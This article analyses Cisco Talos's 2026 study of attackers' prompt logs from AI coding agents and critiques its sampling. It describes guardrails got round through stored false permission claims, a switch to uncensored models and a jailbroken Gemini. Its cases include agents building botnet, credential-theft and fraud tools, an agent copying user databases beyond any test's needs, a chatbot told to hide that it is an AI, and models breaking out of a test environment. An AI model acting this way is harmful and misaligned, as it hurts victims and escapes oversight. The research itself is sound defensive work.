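# Cisco Talos's analysis of attackers' prompt logs from AI coding tools

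## What Talos published and where the logs came from

Cisco Talos is the threat-research arm of Cisco, an American networking and security company. On 4 August 2026 it published *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, an analysis of files that AI coding tools had left on the computers of people who used the tools for crime, fraud and looking for security flaws. Six Talos researchers, Nick Biasini, Dmytro Korzhevin, Jaeson Schultz, Vanja Svajcer, Vitor Ventura and Arnaud Zobec, wrote the post, which its subtitle describes as "a data-driven look" at how adversaries weaponize AI. Talos also gave the report to the news site Axios as an exclusive. Biasini's remarks in the resulting article, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, are the main public account of where the files came from.

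Biasini and colleagues lead with three findings. The first is that threat actors (people or groups that attack or defraud others by computer, or prepare to) are using AI for more and more of their work. The second is that the guardrails AI companies build into their models gave little protection, and most actors got the help they wanted without sophisticated tricks. The third is that skill made a large difference. Novices ended up with crude tools that worked to some extent, while experienced operators built elaborate ones.

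The post sorts the activity into three categories, illustrated with eleven cases. Some actors had a model write malware. Others used AI to run fraud and other criminal operations on a larger scale than they could have alone. Many looked for vulnerabilities, often for the rewards companies pay for reporting them, and Talos struggled to tell criminals from professionals in this category.

This kind of material was new for Talos. Late in 2025, Cisco Talos had written that attackers' use of AI was hard to quantify because most of the help (fixing errors in code, drafting phishing e-mails, reading up on a target) leaves no visible trace in the finished product. The team thought then that only the companies that run the models could observe this use, and that even they had a limited view. The files in the August post come instead from the attacker's own machine.

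### Coding agents and the records they keep

Talos names four tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Each can work as a coding agent, which writes code and runs commands on the user's machine. According to *Commanding attention*, Griggs's overview for the security company Red Canary, these agents usually have direct access to the shell (the program that takes typed commands) and tools for reading and writing files and searching the internet. The user types a goal in ordinary language. The model chooses a command, the tool runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. One sentence from the user can lead to dozens of these steps.

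The coding tool keeps a record of all this on the endpoint, the computer or server where the person runs it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores session transcripts there in plain text so that users can resume a session later. Anthropic also states that the transcripts include anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and text the user pasted in. If the agent opened a file of stolen passwords, the transcript therefore contains those passwords.

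"Prompt log" is a general name for a file in which a coding agent stores what its user asked, often with the model's replies and actions. Griggs prints sample entries from two of the tools. An entry in the Gemini log holds the user's message, the time and a session number. An entry in Claude Code's history file holds the prompt, any pasted content, the time and the project folder. An investigator can learn from these entries what the user wanted, but not whether the model agreed, what it did or whether it worked. That information can be found in a full transcript. Griggs recommended the files to defenders who want to watch for misuse of AI tools on their own machines, but the files also record an attacker's prompts when the attacker runs the tools.

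Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, though users can change the period. A copy of an exposed machine would therefore tend to hold full sessions from only about the last month, and the transcripts of a six-month operation might cover only its final weeks.

At the start of every session, a coding agent also loads any instruction file its user has written in advance, which may be a text file or a stored memory. Codex looks for one before it does any work, first in a folder that applies to all of the user's projects and then in the current project, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. OpenAI's *Customization* distinguishes this standing guidance from memories, which carry over useful context from earlier work. A programmer would normally use an instruction file to tell the agent how to format code or which tests to run. The files were valuable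 to Talos because an operator who writes standing instructions for an agent has to describe the aim and method of the operation in some detail. They can also carry a false premise from one session to the next. For example, one fraud operator had recorded in them that every target had given its approval.

### Guardrails and dual use

Guardrails are the training, filters and account checks an AI company uses to try to stop a model from helping with harm. When they work, the user usually sees the model refuse all or part of the request.

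Computer security is an awkward field for AI models because so much of the work is dual use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its own systems and find the weak points before somebody else does. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws, within limits the company sets. Both involve the same scanning and trial exploits as a criminal intrusion, and often the same software. The difference is whether the owner agreed, which neither the code nor the target's website shows. The model normally has only an authorization claim, the user's unverified statement that they own the system or have permission to test it.

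"It's really tough, honestly, to see a path forward," Biasini told IT Brew in an interview, *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* He pointed out that a security team in the middle of an incident cannot have its model declining to help. In September 2026 a Talos newsletter, *The story behind the intelligence*, used the term "safety penalty" for guardrails that block legitimate defenders. Its example was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose main cloud model refused in July to analyse forensic data during a breach. A stricter model is therefore not automatically better, and a log in which a model helps with an attack tool does not by itself prove that the guardrails failed, because the person asking may have been a defender.

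### How the files reached Talos

Axios, citing Biasini, reports that threat actors accidentally exposed the files online through mistakes in their own security. The notes to *I Pay You $200 a Month!*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode in which Zobec discussed the study, likewise mention "accidental infrastructure leaks". On this account, nobody had to break into anything or obtain a court order, and the AI companies did not supply the data.

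Other investigators have also worked from files that attackers carelessly left exposed. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes five exposed workspaces that the security company linked through a shared network address. Traces on one open server can lead a researcher to others, so logs recovered from many machines may come from only a few people.

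Biasini explains why the files were publicly viewable, but he doesn't say which parts of the internet Talos searched, over what period, or how many exposed servers held no AI files.

Collecting the logs from the endpoint clearly helps to attribute activity on stolen accounts. Axios adds that some actors appeared to be using compromised corporate AI accounts and access tokens instead of paying for their own. In an AI company's account and usage records, this activity would at first appear to be the victim's, but on the endpoint the logs are stored with the thief's other files.

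### What the post discloses about its sample

Biasini and colleagues describe their material in a few lines. They say they gathered "a significant corpus" of files during their research, and they name the four tools. They also say they tried to pick cases that cover the breadth of what they found.

Talos gives no total for actors, machines or sessions in the introduction, the findings or the eleven cases. It states no rule for choosing whose files to include in the corpus or which operations to present as cases, beyond wanting breadth. Most cases are undated. The press coverage does not supply the missing details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, published the same day as the post, also has no count of actors or sessions.

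The post also rarely names the models. In many cases it refers only to "AI" or "the AI assistant". Knowing the tool only partly helps identify the model, because some tools, such as Cursor, let users choose among models from several companies. This weakens Biasini and colleagues' strong claim that the failure of guardrails was not specific to any model or platform. They have seen the files and may well be right, but readers of the post cannot check the claim or find out whether newer models did better than older ones.

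The amount and type of material vary widely from case to case. Talos had 64 sessions from a Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator who tested shopping and health-care sites, but only five in another case. A Chinese-speaking operator left just two sessions, in which the agent took more than 4,200 actions. In the case Axios retold, a French-speaking actor built a system that used a publicly known flaw called React2Shell to collect credentials. Talos had no conversations from that case, so it reconstructed the operation from the instruction file, the code and the output on the server. Those files give a good picture of what the operator built and how large it was, but they don't show whether the model ever objected or how much of the design came from the human.

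Some of the cases were also already public. The post acknowledges earlier reporting on a Russian fraud operation. For Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions unattended, it refers readers to a full analysis published separately (by Oasis Security, according to Infosecurity Magazine). If another team's report agrees with Talos, it is therefore worth first checking whether both describe the same operator.

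### What a sample of this kind can support

One genuine log of this kind can be enough to show that something happened. If a transcript contains a request for a password-guessing tool, the code the model wrote in reply, and the output when the tool ran, then a model did help somebody build and run such a tool, whatever the company's policy was.

The evidence is better still where files of different kinds agree. One operator mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and Talos could set the mining scripts beside the records of the mining pool, which confirmed payments to the operator's wallet. (The same case is a warning against reading too much into such files. The operator used AI all over the servers, yet Biasini and colleagues found nothing in the conversations that directly connected it with making or deploying the mining tools. They say so plainly.)

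The post can't be used to estimate how often something happens, because it gives no denominators. Estimating what share of attackers use coding agents would require at least the number of attackers' machines Talos examined and the number that held no agent files. Estimating how often models refuse would require the number of harmful requests and the number of refusals. Talos could probably count the refusals in part of its corpus, since full transcripts include the models' replies. It did count other things in them, such as more than 500 shell commands in the 64 sessions, but it published no count of refusals.

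The post instead says that "most actors" could get a model to comply. Even if that is exactly right, it counts people, so it doesn't show how often models refused. An actor who was refused nine times and got through on the tenth attempt would count as a success. The statement that use of AI is "exploding" has a similar weakness, because showing a trend requires counts from at least two dates.

Talos's analysis is "data-driven" in its account of individual operations. Talos worked from original documents, quotes them and reports exact figures where it has them, which is much more than most writing about criminals and AI can offer. The label is too strong for conclusions about attackers in general. Doctors would call this type of evidence a case series, a set of carefully described patients that can show what a disease can do but not how common it is. Biasini and colleagues support one of the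 post's biggest claims, that the era of agentic attackers has effectively arrived, with an incident from outside the corpus, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into live systems in July 2026. They make clear that no criminal was involved.

Talos's sample consists of people who left their files open to the internet. Careful actors, who lock their servers and delete their logs, are missing or rare, and there is no reason to think that they use AI in the same way. Talos describes its prompt logs as a by-product of cloud-based AI, so people who run a model on their own hardware may also be missing. Axios observed that the hackers used "mostly closed" models (those that a company runs and does not release for download), but this may reflect where Talos looked as much as what criminals prefer. In a June 2026 episode of the Beers with Talos podcast, *AI Is Finding Bugs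 Faster. Now What?*, Biasini discussed why local models might be more attractive to attackers.

The sample is also biased in a less obvious way, which fairly clearly makes guardrails look weaker than they are, though nobody knows by how much. Someone who gives up after a model refuses to help never builds a server full of tools and stolen data that could be left exposed, while someone the model helps may well build one. Suppose that models stop half of all would-be offenders, and that those who get help are five times as likely to end up with an exposed server. The sample would then contain five people whom a model helped for every one it stopped, so guardrails would appear to fail for 83 per cent of actors when the true figure is 50.

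People write prompts to get something from the model, so what they say about themselves may be untrue. Talos concluded that one operator, whose targets seemed to be live services, was lying about taking part in a hacking competition. Other users may be telling the truth when they say, for example, that they are testing a client's website, and Biasini and colleagues concede that they often could not tell whether such claims were true. The post describes its logs as coming from threat actors' endpoints, but one person in the sample worked inside a real bug bounty programme, kept a list of the systems that were off limits, and looked to Talos like a legitimate researcher. If the "most actors" in the headline finding include people like this, the finding counts some appropriate help from the model as failure.

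Talos's finding about skill is partly circular. Talos had no independent test of what each actor could do, so it judged their ability from the same folders that held the results, using signs such as duplicated scripts, basic questions to the model and unsecured credentials. This means a poor result can count as evidence of the low skill that is then used to explain it. The pattern is plausible, and the conversations gave Talos some evidence besides the finished product. But showing that skill makes the difference would require measuring it before observing what people do with the tool.

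Last, Cisco sells security products, and Talos helps to make them. In a company slide deck, *Talos and the evolving threat landscape* (2025), the first item under the team's role is to build detection logic that improves Cisco products. Biasini's lesson for Axios, "Don't trust model guardrails", is convenient for a firm that sells protection, and Cisco had reached it before. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on another Cisco study, a test of 15 models, which concluded that the security perimeter has to move outside the model. In the week of the August post, Cisco Talos' newsletter *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* summarised the new findings for customers and told them to bring AI into their own defences. The summary describes actors "successfully bypassing guardrails" and leaves out the times when the guardrails held. The post itself is more candid and includes models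 that required proof of permission before continuing, as well as a break-in that the agent attempted repeatedly and finally recorded as a failure.

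## Cases in which AI built criminals' software

Cisco Talos puts four of its cases under the heading "AI as a malicious software engineer". One attacker wanted to knock computers offline, another to find out which old e-mail addresses still work, a third to steal passwords and keys, and the fourth to mine cryptocurrency on strangers' machines. Talos rates none of them as a good programmer, but three knew some other part of their trade, and that knowledge shows in what they got from the model.

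### Flooding tools for hijacked Android TVs

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many machines at once to send a website or network more traffic than it can handle, until it stops responding. The machines usually belong to people who don't know someone else controls them. Security researchers call each of these machines a bot and the collection a botnet.

The first operator described the job to the model as a stress test of DDoS protection for a home network. The model asked about the target and then wrote the tools. Cisco Talos found that the prompts showed clear intent but little understanding of programming. The model did all of the development, while the operator described what the tools should do and complained when they didn't work, such as when bots failed to connect properly or the program file was too big for the server. The operator also told the model to remove the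 authentication, which checks who is connecting. Talos doesn't explain which check this was, but removing one from a system that commands other people's devices looks like a risk to the operator too, since a rival might take the devices over.

The complaints also showed that the operator was not testing a home network, since that would not require bots on Android TVs. Later messages indicated that the operator controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model objected increasingly firmly as this emerged, but it had already provided the basic tools.

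The figure of nearly 2,000 comes only from the conversation, and Talos says only that the operator "seemed" to control that many. Talos reports no attacks. It writes that the operator could start to make money from them if the model kept helping, which was by then in doubt. The operator couldn't repair the code without the model, and so had to persuade it again each time something broke.

The published account also leaves open how a novice gained control of 2,000 televisions and whether the model helped. A beginner could plausibly have used a method like the one described in Mediasat's *Новий ботнет захопив понад 30 тисяч телеприставок на Android TV* (2026), a Ukrainian article on research by the Nokia Deepfield team. The operators of Katana, a botnet of at least 30,000 cheap television boxes, rent access to home networks through proxy services, look for uncertified boxes with an open debugging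 interface, and take them over without an elaborate exploit.

A botnet of 2,000 devices is small by criminal standards. Katana can generate up to 150 gigabits of traffic per second, or about 5 megabits per device. At that rate, 2,000 devices would produce about 10 gigabits per second, probably enough to overwhelm an ordinary rented server. The U.S. Justice Department's press release *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (March 2026) describes attacks about 3,000 times as large. They came from four botnets with more than three million devices in total, whose operators sold access to other criminals. One of the four, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices through unofficial Android TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

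Botnets compete fiercely for the boxes. Katana removes other botnets' software and then keeps them out, and Mediasat reports that rivals have learned to remove Katana in turn. Some boxes are already under a botnet operator's control when they leave the factory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes a network of more than 1.3 million boxes, taken down in November 2026, that used a back door built in by the manufacturer. The beginner might therefore have soon lost control of the 2,000 televisions to another botnet.

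Nokia's researchers suspected that AI had helped to write Katana too. They pointed to needlessly long lists of programs for the malware to block, including a text editor that would have no use on a television, although they also saw manual work in the command server and other parts. Talos has much better evidence of who wrote the flooding tools, because it had the conversation with the AI, while Nokia's researchers had only the finished code.

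### A bulk-mail platform with broken signatures

The second operator had tens of millions of address records, sorted by audience, including one set of 20 million shoppers, and wanted to know which addresses still worked. According to Cisco Talos, the operator tested them by sending real messages, rather than using a validation service as e-mail marketing firms commonly do, and counted each successful delivery as a sign that the mailbox was still active. The operator dropped addresses where delivery failed permanently, and the remaining ones became more valuable for later campaigns. The same traffic showed how much mail each provider would accept from the operator's servers.

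The test message looked like a routine notice about a social website's privacy policy. The software rotated five subject lines evenly so that the operator could compare them, and an invisible one-pixel image recorded when a recipient opened the message. The website had existed, and between 2009 and 2011 people complained publicly that it asked new members for their e-mail login details and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Talos traces the old site and the 2026 mailings to the same operator. The scheme is closer to spam than to hacking. The model's replies included objections about deception before it complied.

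Eventually the operator connected the tested addresses to the launch of a mobile game, apparently still in development. The model planned a four-message campaign that used a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to stir up interest before revealing the game. Later drafts included an unsupported claim that 12,000 people were already taking part. Talos could confirm from the logs that the model wrote these drafts, but not that anybody sent them.

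Five sessions record the platform's development. The model was its main developer and also ran the live servers. The operator often gave only the desired outcome, sometimes in as few words as "u do it", and expected the model to inspect the server, choose a method, make the changes and check the result. But the operator also supplied several of the ideas behind the platform's design. Talos says the operator had a good understanding of how mail queues behave, how providers judge a sender's reputation and slow down suspicious traffic, and why delivery data is useful.

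The platform never worked properly during the period the logs cover. The worst fault concerned DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a system in which the sending server adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving provider checks the signature to confirm that the domain named in it authorized the mail. Google's monitoring service for senders showed a DKIM pass rate of 0.0% day after day, and Gmail eventually began to limit the operator's mail as a result. This damaged the platform's central purpose, because when Gmail holds back a message over a failed signature, the sender cannot tell whether anyone uses the mailbox.

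The platform's figures were also unreliable. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered. A large batch of old addresses almost certainly includes some dead ones, so the count was probably wrong, as the operator noticed. Other faults included a program that queued far more mail than the platform could deliver, dashboards that loaded endlessly, and a memory leak that crashed the page.

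Talos found that the model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had introduced. At one point the operator asked it to reconstruct who had changed what and when. Because the sessions contain both the changes and the repairs, they are unusually direct evidence of the quality of the model's help.

Talos assesses the operator as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator with novice-to-intermediate development skills, and concludes that AI significantly expanded what this person could do in practice. That seems right for building the platform, which the operator could hardly have done alone. It is less clear whether the platform succeeded as a business. The lists held tens of millions of entries, but Talos gives no total for the mailboxes the platform confirmed.

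### A credential harvester built on React2Shell

React2Shell is a flaw in React Server Components, part of the React software for building websites. It lets an outsider run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. React (2025) disclosed the flaw on 3 December, rated its severity 10.0, the highest possible score, and released a fix the same day.

The third operator wanted the passwords, cloud account keys, code repository access tokens, and source code on such servers. The model gathered public research on the flaw and expanded published code that demonstrated it. A fix was therefore already available, and the operation depended on owners not having installed it.

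The resulting system had two stages. A fast scanner searched long lists of web addresses for servers likely to be vulnerable, and a slower program then tried to break in and copy whatever looked useful. Cisco Talos also describes programs for making money from the stolen data. One extracted accounts at eight bulk-mail services, another sent mail through stolen accounts, and others checked the balances of cryptocurrency wallets.

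Talos had no conversations to read, so it had to infer the division of labour from the instruction file and the tools. The operator set the goals and working rules, compiled the list of targets and ran the system. The rules required the coding agent to be as thorough as possible and to start several research agents before writing code for any new service. A separate permissions file approved 121 kinds of command in advance, including checks on whether stolen credentials still worked, so the agent rarely had to stop and ask. Talos thinks, with medium confidence, that the operator probably speaks French. The working notes are in French, and the instruction file records that the user gives the tool voice input in French. Axios calls the AI tool "undisclosed", so the result cannot be linked to a particular model.

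The input list contained 9,180 hosts, and the names of the collected files show output from 54 targets, or about 0.6%. This isn't necessarily a success rate, because it is unclear from the published account what the 9,180 hosts were. If they were raw candidates for the scanner, many would have been updated or never vulnerable, and 0.6% would be unremarkable. If the scanner had already picked them out as promising, 0.6% would suggest that either the scanner or the break-in program worked badly. Talos found brittle detection logic in the code, which fits the second possibility but doesn't prove it.

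The number 54 also understates the size of the project. The instruction file mentions an original list of 90 million web addresses and 286 gigabytes of earlier results, and a checkpoint shows that one run had reached line 18,222,511. The file also counts 138 validated mail-server configurations and 239 unique keys for two commercial mail services. Some of this may have come from another source, since the file describes the project's purpose as extracting credentials from configuration files that developers had left exposed in their code repositories. But these are the operator's own working figures, and only some can be compared with recovered output.

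The software had the faults of code that nobody had reviewed carefully. Talos lists mislabeled vulnerabilities, duplicated code, exaggerated functions, and features that didn't work as advertised. It rates the operator as a novice-to-intermediate software developer but an intermediate systems and threat operator, better at running an intrusion than at building the technology for one. Talos saw no sign of original vulnerability research.

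Other attacks on the same flaw allow a rough comparison. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server whose operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. In the transcripts, Claude Code reads the scanner's existing code, investigates missed targets, reviews test results and documents the project. This operator sorted victims by value and concentrated on finance, cryptocurrency and retail, while the French-speaking operator took whatever was vulnerable. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* covers an earlier campaign that ran on automated scripts, and mentions no use of AI. Bill and Jones's *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (2026) analyses a smaller case, in which a script used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software. The script had reached a decoy server run by their employer, the security company Darktrace.

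| Operation using React2Shell | Source | Evidence that AI took part | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking operator | Cisco Talos | Instruction file and tools, no conversations | Output from 54 targets |
| Bissa scanner | The DFIR Report | Claude Code transcripts and OpenClaw logs | More than 900 confirmed compromises |
| UAT-10608 | Cisco Talos | None mentioned | 766 hosts compromised within 24 hours |
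| Mining script | Bill and Jones | Style of the code and AI-detection software | 91 infected hosts |

The campaign with no reported AI use compromised about 14 times as many systems as the French-speaking operator did. This doesn't show that AI made no difference, partly because Cisco Talos studied the larger campaign through the stolen data and the web page that displayed it, which wouldn't necessarily reveal how the attackers wrote their scripts. But large automated theft through this flaw clearly didn't require a system like the French-speaking operator's. The evidence better supports the claim that a model let a person with modest programming skills take part.

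### Mining cryptocurrency on torrent clients

The fourth operator used other people's computers to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. Mining earns small amounts of the currency in return for computing work, and the computer's owner pays for the electricity. The operator got in through Deluge and qBittorrent, two BitTorrent file-sharing programs, on machines where the programs' control pages were open to the internet.

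The operator tried blank, default and weak passwords rather than exploiting a software flaw. Cisco Talos found a list of 814 accessible Deluge installations, most of which still used the default password. The operator had far less success with qBittorrent, logging in to 68 of more than 8,800 control pages tested, or under 1%. On Deluge, the better-documented route, the operator then uploaded a plug-in that could run commands on the machine and used it to start the mining software.

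At the peak, 582 miners were connected. If each miner corresponds to one installation, that is about two thirds of the 882 installations the operator could log in to. Talos found payments in the mining pool's records, so the operation earned money, but the post doesn't give the amount.

Bill and Jones could look up what the attacker had made from the mining script they studied, because mining pools publish statistics for each wallet even though Monero itself hides transactions. The 91 infected hosts were earning about £1.33 a day, and the campaign had brought in about £5 in total. At the same rate per machine, 582 miners would earn roughly £8.50 a day. The real figure could be well above or below this, since computers differ in power and 582 was a maximum, but it was probably not large.

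The operator spent much of their effort keeping the machines mining. Scripts looked for hosts that had dropped out, logged back in to them and restarted the miner. An attempt to make the mining restart automatically every 15 minutes worked on relatively few machines, according to the logs. Talos also found protocol mistakes, duplicated repair scripts that each dealt with a narrow problem, and exposed credentials.

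AI's role here is hard to establish because the recovered conversations don't link it to the mining tools. They show the operator using a model as a systems administrator, giving it server passwords and asking it to log in, inspect services, repair a failing login system, schedule tasks and test the changes. In one typical request, written in Turkish, the operator asked why a login service was returning an error after they had set up automatic renewal of its access tokens. The model tried to connect to the server and diagnosed the service.

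In several prompts, the operator also explored a more ambitious system, in which one AI instance would assign work to others on different servers and the operator would send instructions through the messaging service Telegram. Talos found no evidence that such a system ever went into operation.

The model may have helped with the mining tools in sessions that the operator deleted or that Talos didn't recover. The operator could equally have written the tools by hand or adapted somebody else's. Because the surviving conversations don't show which happened, the case is weak evidence of what AI contributes to this kind of crime, and the operator's 582 miners can't be used to measure what the model achieved.

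Talos assesses the operator as intermediate, with novice-to-intermediate development skills, and strongly believes that they speak Turkish. It adds that AI "appears to have helped" make up for the operator's uneven skills by supplying commands, code and troubleshooting on demand. This fairly describes the server work in the transcripts, but applying it to the mining operation would be a guess.

Bill and Jones had the malware but no record of the conversation. They attributed the malware to a model because it had thorough comments, it included a line declaring an educational purpose, and AI-detection software flagged it. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but their claim that a single prompting session was enough to produce the tool is much harder to support, because nobody has published the session.

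### What the operators still had to supply

In the Android TV, bulk-mail and React2Shell cases, the model did most of the programming. In the transcripts from the Turkish-speaking operator, it also did most of the server work, and that operator's mining tools may also have come from a model. The operators still had to find what code alone doesn't provide, such as hijacked televisions, address lists, unpatched servers and machines with weak passwords.

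The operators also had to judge whether the software worked. The mail operator showed little interest in reading the code but knew enough about mail to see that 2,050 deliveries out of 2,050 couldn't be right. The Android TV operator had no comparable knowledge and found out about faults when bots failed to connect. This suggests a narrower version of Talos's finding about skill, that knowing the trade can partly make up for not knowing how to program because it lets the operator catch the model's mistakes. Axios reports that novices struggled to get beyond making the tools for an attack. The Android TV case fits that description, since the operator had tools and bots but is not known to have carried out an attack.

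All four projects had lasting faults, but only the bulk-mail sessions clearly show a model causing many of them. The duplicated code in the React2Shell system may have come from the model, the operator or the public code they started with. In the mining case, nothing ties the faults to AI. Criminal software was often faulty long before people had models to help write it, and Talos doesn't compare these tools with ones written without AI.

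The four also share poor security practices, though this is partly because Talos found them through files left in the open. Having a capable model at work on the servers didn't fix the problem. The mail operator accepted weak protection for passwords and services on a platform that the model had largely built and was running. The mining operator gave the model server passwords in the conversation so that it could log in, which also put the passwords in the session logs.

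## Cases in which AI agents ran fraud and intrusions

The bulk-mail operator had to go back to the model for every repair. In three of Talos's other cases, the operators gave the AI standing instructions so they could ask it less often. One operator used the AI for cryptocurrency fraud, and another used it to attack small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. The third case is Hephaestus, the toolkit that ran intrusions unattended.

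### A fraud operator's standing instructions

The fraud operator, who probably speaks Russian, kept the instructions in the model's memory. According to Cisco Talos, they introduced the operator as a penetration tester, told the model where to find stored credentials and scanning scripts, and asserted permission to attack every target. Talos considers an authorization claim stored in this way a more durable means of getting around guardrails than arguing over each request. The instructions also took account of the limited amount of text a model can handle in one session, which suggests some experience with AI tools. (The operator was less careful about anonymity, since file paths in the memory contained a username.)

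The main project was a chatbot for defrauding people, especially of cryptocurrency. The operator specified its tone, supplied keys and credentials, and ordered it never to reveal that it was an AI. Other parts of the system scanned for targets and looked for neglected web addresses that an outsider could take over. The agent also had to verify any login it found before saving it, a check the operator had to write into the instructions because no person was trying the passwords by hand.

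Another team had already written about this operator, so Talos concentrates on the use of AI and says little about the fraud. Its account doesn't show that the fraud cost anyone money. The earlier report is almost certainly *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* by the security company Trend Micro, since both reports quote nearly identical instructions from the model's memory. Trend Micro describes a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, aimed at supporters of Donald Trump's political movement. From September 2025 the operator used a jailbroken Gemini model (one manipulated into ignoring its guardrails) to write posts in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, set up servers, rotate stolen access keys, predict victims' passwords and run a QAnon-themed chatbot. Trend Micro counted 73 probably stolen keys to online services and 29 cracked administrator logins, and found at least one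 victim whose wallets the operator had emptied.

The operation also began years before it used AI. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) reports that the operator posed as an American veteran and ran it mostly by hand between 2021 and 2025. This kind of fraud depends on an audience that trusts the source, and the operator had spent about four years gathering one before using the model to do the writing. The 17,000 subscribers therefore can't be credited to AI, although some may have joined after the change.

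A follow-up, Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, draws on more than 200 session logs from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It describes how the operator moved a working botnet's command server in six minutes while doing only 11% of the work. The operator stated the aim in plain Russian, and the AI designed the new setup, wrote the code, installed it and fixed the faults. The speed is impressive, but the botnet consisted of only eight dental clinic PCs, according to The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026). The 11% is also hard to interpret, because the decision to move a server may take one sentence while the move takes dozens of commands.

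The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026 and show an average of about six sessions a day. The operator apparently came back often to set the next task, although the AI kept its instructions between sessions and did long stretches of work within them. The operator also used the AI to crack passwords and break into the sites of merchants who used WordPress, a common system for running websites. A telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada appears in the logs only as a plan.

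### An agent for attacking Telegram apps

A Spanish-speaking operator in the logs Talos analyzed built an AI agent to find and exploit weaknesses in Telegram Mini Apps, which are small web applications that open inside Telegram. Many of them are games, and some let users connect a cryptocurrency wallet, which makes them attractive to thieves.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework that The DFIR Report also found on the Bissa scanner's server. Tom's Hardware, in a report on an AI-run intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, said that anyone can download OpenClaw and that its makers did not build it for attacks. The operator's configuration files gave the agent a name, the character of a criminal hacker, a memory, a working method and standing instructions. They also held reference material on draining wallets and manipulating smart contracts, which are programs that move cryptocurrency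 automatically when set conditions are met. Talos found that no other operator in its cases had built an operation so completely around AI.

The operator first tried to get a model to find vulnerabilities in one app. When it objected, the operator switched to an uncensored model, which rarely refuses requests, and guided it through the apps with a series of prompts until they had a settled testing method. The operator then put the agent into an autonomous mode, in which it applied the method to a list of targets without further guidance and reported the flaws it found. A separate bot coordinated the work.

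The reports describe real flaws that the agent had exploited. Some apps still contained a developers' test mode that let outsiders skip the login, and others let the user's own device decide what the user was allowed to do. Other flaws let an attacker fake a deposit or take over a wallet.

In at least one app, the agent went far beyond what a tester needs to prove a flaw. It copied the database, which covered more than 1,300 users and included several hundred wallet records for TON, a cryptocurrency used on Telegram. It also extracted the token that controls the app's Telegram bot and confirmed that the token worked. It then exploited the game's internal economy to reach the top of the leaderboard and prepared a withdrawal.

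Talos does not report that the withdrawal went through or that anybody lost money, and it doesn't say what the several hundred wallet records contained. If they held only addresses, the attacker could have looked up the wallets' balances but not spent them, so the number of records doesn't show how many wallets were emptied, if any. For some other attacks, such as renaming a victim's bot and watching how its payment channel reacted, Talos cites a diary that the agent kept. The diary is useful evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but its claims about results need checking against other files, as does the bulk-mail platform's report that all its messages arrived.

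The operator also had several Android apps. One was a modified version of Telegram that opened Mini Apps and extracted the data they use to recognise a user. The attacks abused this data. The other apps were copies of victims' products. The simpler copy displayed a victim's branding and sent its users through the operator's referral bot, presumably to collect referral rewards.

The more elaborate copy completely rebuilt a game called SweetBirds under the name RedBirds. Players could deposit, exchange and withdraw money in it, and when they connected a wallet, the traffic went to a server the operator controlled. A second app gave the operator an administrator's console for the same server. Talos concludes from the console that RedBirds was a working product rather than an experiment, which is reasonable, since a demonstration wouldn't need one. But the player's app still referred to the original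 game's server, which could mean that the operator deliberately relied on that server or that the copy was unfinished. Talos doesn't report any downloads or deposits. It also doesn't say how much of the copying the agent did, although the modified Telegram app carried the agent's name.

### Hephaestus

The Hephaestus toolkit divided an intrusion among more than a dozen agents, according to Talos, whereas the agent that attacked Telegram apps had one coordinator and one method. Its agents included a scout, a hunter, a navigator, a strike agent, and specialists for cloud services and for the systems that developers use to build and release software. Fifteen numbered playbooks each covered one stage of the work. Hephaestus bought information about its victims from paid services that collect leaked data, scan the internet or track security threats, then used it to break in and secure lasting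 access without human action.

Oasis Security, the South Korean company behind the fuller analysis, announced its findings on 28 May 2026, more than two months before Talos's post. The South Korean business newspaper 머니투데이 reported in *"AI 해커, 탈취 계정 텔레그램서 판매"…'AI 공격' 현실로* (2026) that the company had obtained the toolkit itself, which was built on Claude Code. One instruction file controlled the sequence from reconnaissance to the final report, and another defined the agents' roles.

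A second 머니투데이 article, *"AI가 스스로 해킹한다"…국내 대학도 털렸다* (2026), reports six cooperating agents, about half of Talos's figure. Both lists include a scout, a hunter and a strike agent. The two teams may have counted differently, or Talos may have recovered a later, larger version.

Oasis Security's evidence of actual intrusions is fairly strong. It found attacks on government bodies and educational institutions in Indonesia and Bangladesh that combined several known flaws, in some cases to gain full control of a server. The attackers installed back doors on web servers, opened databases and collected account details. For a South Korean university, Oasis Security had operating logs, records of installed back doors and some stolen account details, 머니투데이 reports. It also found scripts for getting into a business management system, but these are evidence only of an attempted intrusion.

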